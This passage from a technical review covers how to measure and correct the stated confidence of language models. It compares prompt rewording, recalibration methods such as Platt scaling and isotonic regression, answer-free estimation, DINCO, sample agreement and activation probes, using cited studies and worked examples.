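| Old | 99% / 75% | +9 | +15 | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.69 |
| New | 91% / 85% | +1 | +25 | 0.070 | 0.143 | 0.69 |

Pooled ECE falls by a third because calibration improves on the easy questions, which outnumber the hard ones three to one. On the hard questions, overconfidence rises from 15 points to 25. AUROC doesn't change, and the Brier score worsens by an amount that could easily be dismissed as noise.

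The practical harm is greater than those averages suggest. If people check every answer with a stated confidence below 80%, they will check all 100 hard answers under the old prompt, including 40 of the model's 70 mistakes, but no answers under the new one.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, treats the Brier score as a main result and ECE as a secondary check. Putting the Brier score first keeps a model from looking good by always guessing the average. But the Brier score is still an average, so it can't replace splitting the results by difficulty.

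### Rewording the prompt

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested open models with one to eight billion parameters under five versions of each prompt. Overconfidence was worst on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options each. Five models got 16% to 29% right, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed that excess by less than 10 points in four of the five models. In the fifth, Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 60 points to 32, but the lower figure comes from only one version of the prompt, because too many replies to the other versions had no readable score.

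Unreadable replies were a bigger problem for Mistral 7B. With one version of the prompt, it gave a readable score in 42% of its replies on MMLU-Pro and in only 0.2% on a set of film reviews. With another version, it gave one in at least 95% of its replies on every set. A researcher who drops unreadable replies may therefore compare two prompts on different questions. If a new prompt made a model leave out the score on its hardest questions, the remaining answers could look better calibrated even though the model's calibration had not improved.

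The program that marks the answers can also create a false result. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason step by step through school science questions, average accuracy appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Their program looked for the answer letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line. A better program scored the same replies at 76%. A prompt that changes how answers are laid out could therefore appear to add about 60 points of overconfidence.

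Stated confidence that stays the same under rewording isn't necessarily reliable. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tried ten wordings of the answering instruction and compared ten confidence methods on 11 models, including GPT-4o. Stated confidence typically varied by only one or two points between wordings that produced the same answer, but it also changed little when the answer changed. On two of the question sets, scores differed by only 3 and 7 points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

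A simulation in the same paper shows how the usual measures can miss this. The simulated forecaster knows exactly how hard each question is but never looks at the answer. It gets an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it would assign the same confidence to a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question. A tester can check for this by showing the model both answers and comparing its confidence in each.

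Rewording the request for confidence has a larger effect than rewording the request for an answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used several equivalent wordings to ask DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for their confidence in the same fixed answers. Confidence scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. A prompt fix that moves confidence by five points therefore has no more effect than an ordinary change of wording.

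Both models' original scores separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude. But the study had only 99 trivia questions, of which DeepSeek got nine wrong and Claude eight. With nine wrong answers, each one determines a ninth of the AUROC, so a single confident mistake can lower it by as much as 0.11.

Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident, because right answers get marked wrong. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that the program had marked wrong and found seven that were right. Correcting those and removing one disputed question raised accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Claude. They didn't check the answers marked right, so some of those may be wrong.

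### Recalibration

Once someone has graded a few hundred answers, they can use them to correct the model's confidence scores. Recalibration fits a function from the model's stated confidence to its actual accuracy, then applies that function to new scores. This calculates the adjustment outside the model, whereas Fang and colleagues put a model's track record in its prompt and left the adjustment to the model.

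Here is a small example with 400 marked answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 80% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 90% | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% |

The model's average confidence was 86%, and its accuracy was 65%. Replacing each score with the number in the last column closes that gap and lowers the Brier score from 0.254 to 0.203. These figures overstate how well the method works because they come from the same answers used to build the map, so a fair test needs new answers. Even with 100 answers marked 95%, the measured accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about seven points.

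A smooth formula needs less data than a separate correction for each score. Platt scaling uses two numbers, $a$ and $b$, chosen to fit the marked answers:

$$\hat c=\sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(c)+b\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence, $\hat c$ is the corrected one, and $\sigma$ turns a logit back into a probability. Temperature scaling is the special case with $b=0$ and $a=1/T$. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. All of these methods change the confidence but not the answers, as *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) points out, so they can't reduce accuracy as a prompt can.

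Platt scaling is strictly increasing when $a$ is positive, so it keeps the scores in the same order and leaves AUROC unchanged. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), $a$ was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task. Isotonic regression can give different scores the same corrected value, and these ties can change AUROC slightly.

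The choice of formula can matter a lot. *Wired for Overconfidence* tested several by fitting them on half of the answers and applying them to the rest. For Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, ECE was 0.568 before correction, 0.302 after temperature scaling, 0.075 after isotonic regression and 0.008 after Platt scaling. Temperature scaling did badly because it can't move a score from above 50% to below it. Its remaining error is about what a model would get by stating 50% every time and being right 20% of the time.

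A low ECE after recalibration may also not mean that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yang and colleagues applied isotonic regression to Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on SimpleQA, where the model is right only 3% of the time. Their version of the Brier score improved from 0.467 to 0.027, but stating 3% for every question would have scored 0.030 or better. The rank correlation between confidence and success was close to zero both before recalibration (0.02) and after it (0.04). The recalibrated confidence reflected how rarely the model is right on SimpleQA, which is useful to know but doesn't help anyone find the few right answers.

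Recalibration can fail on a new task for the same reason that a uniform cut does. The map in the example turns 90% into 70%. If the model's 90% answers to harder questions are right 40% of the time, the corrected score is still 30 points too high. If its 90% answers to easier questions are right 97% of the time, the correction turns 7 points of underconfidence into 27. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that maps transferred unevenly between datasets and models, so a map fitted on one dataset may work on a second, while a map fitted on the second fails on the first. That study corrected confidence from token probabilities, but written scores would be open to the same problem.

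### Asking before the model answers

Answer-free confidence estimation is based on the idea that a model may be less overconfident if it hasn't just given an answer. The model estimates its score on ten questions in one prompt and answers them in another. Xu and colleagues also used this method in their tests of expert and layman roles. The table compares ECE under an ordinary request for an answer and a confidence score with ECE under this method.

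| Questions | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert chemistry | 0.507 → 0.222 | 0.518 → 0.217 | 0.485 → 0.161 |
| College biology | 0.014 → 0.171 | 0.042 → 0.171 | 0.040 → 0.036 |
| Average of nine sets | 0.270 → 0.145 | 0.332 → 0.138 | 0.232 → 0.132 |

(The averages come from the paper's individual results, because its summary column swaps Claude and GPT-4o. The 58% improvement that the paper credits to GPT-4o belongs to Claude.)

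Part of the benefit could come from asking about ten questions at once. A fairer comparison is a prompt that asked the models to answer ten questions and then estimate how many they got right. Average ECE under that prompt was 0.247 for Llama, 0.387 for Claude and 0.179 for GPT-4o, so separating the estimate from the answers seems to help.

The method helped most where overconfidence was worst, but it made calibration worse for Llama and Claude on easy biology questions. Their confidence stayed fairly flat across levels of difficulty, so the method acted much like lowering confidence on every question. GPT-4o's confidence followed difficulty more closely than before, but the method could still lower it too far. On 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 25% and its accuracy was 36%. The paper reports an ECE of 0.06 for those questions, which must be a mistake, because ECE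 can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.11 here.

Answer-free estimation requires only one short extra request for every ten questions. But a user can't tell from an estimate of "seven out of ten" which three answers to check. To find out, the user would have to ask about each question separately, as Yang and colleagues did.

### Dividing by confidence in rival answers

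Models often give high confidence to several answers that can't all be right. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* uses this inconsistency to correct the score. The method, DINCO, has the model generate rival answers and asks for its confidence in each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the main answer, $c_0$, by the total:

$$c'=\frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\;c_0+\sum_i w_i c_i\right)}$$

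The weight $w_i$ lies between 0 and 1. It is low for a rival that repeats another or doesn't contradict the main answer. Suppose a model gives 80% to its own answer and 70% and 50% to two distinct rivals. The total is 200%, so the corrected confidence is 80/200, or 40%. DINCO then averages this with the agreement among five sampled answers. If four of the five match the main answer, the final confidence is 60%.

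Each rival needs a separate question, because a model that sees them all in one list can make its percentages add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency. The correction also barely changes the original score when the model is highly confident in a misconception and gives every rival a score near zero.

With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, DINCO lowered ECE from 0.240 to 0.097 and raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.879. With GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, it lowered ECE from 0.547 to 0.089 and raised AUROC from 0.644 to 0.786. In these tests, both the baseline and DINCO used P(True), which comes from token probabilities.

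A user who can see only the model's text has less information about its confidence. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own confidence scores on SimpleQA, their ECE was 0.161 and their AUROC only 0.605. Simple agreement among ten samples had a higher ECE, 0.220, but a much better AUROC, 0.750, so it would have been the better way to decide which answers to check.

In these tests, DINCO made ten calls to the model and used about 32% more computation than ten-sample agreement. The extra computation doesn't explain its advantage on TriviaQA, because the agreement method barely improved with 100 samples.

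### Agreement and probes

Confidence can be estimated without the number the model writes, either by measuring how often its sampled answers agree or by training a probe on its activations. Running a probe takes less compute than generating a single token, but it requires access to the model's internals and, for training, a set of answers marked right or wrong.

Yang and colleagues compared both with stated confidence on TriviaQA, where adding examples to the prompt had made the stated scores slightly worse. The table uses their version of the Brier score.

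| Method | Extra cost for each question | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One written reply | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |

| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | One written reply | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.081 |
| Agreement among 5 samples | 5 full answers | 0.123 | 0.143 | 0.127 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 20 full answers | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.141 |
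| Probe | Less than one token | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

For Olmo and Qwen, whose stated confidence scores were poor, agreement and the probe did much better than recalibration. For gpt-oss-20b, recalibrating the stated scores worked best, and agreement was worse than doing nothing. If a model's stated scores are already informative, they may only need their overall level corrected.

More samples helped Olmo and Qwen but not gpt-oss-20b, because extra samples can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples repeated the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude, well below that of the models' stated confidence.

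Some published results make agreement among samples look better than it is. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples from Gemma 3 4B, but that signal counts how many samples were correct. This requires the answer key, so nobody could use it on a new question.

The same study gives clearer evidence for probes. On TriviaQA, Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability across possible first tokens reached 0.701, and a probe reached 0.805.

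Probes can fail badly on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a probe trained on Qwen3-8B's answers to SimpleQA scored 0.031 on that set, where lower is better. A probe trained on competition mathematics, where the model is usually right, scored 0.857 on SimpleQA, almost as bad as stating 100% for every question (about 0.94). A probe trained on TriviaQA, a more closely related set, scored 0.059. The marked answers therefore have to come from questions similar to those the probe will be used on, as with recalibration. On TriviaQA and school arithmetic, sampling ten answers to each training question gave probes about as good as sampling 100.

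Someone who can retrain a model can also try to put the missing information into its stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* trained Gemma on confidence targets based on how often its sampled answers were right. The preregistered version kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly, so nearly every target was high, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When the researcher added questions that the model usually got wrong, AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model almost always wrote 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points.
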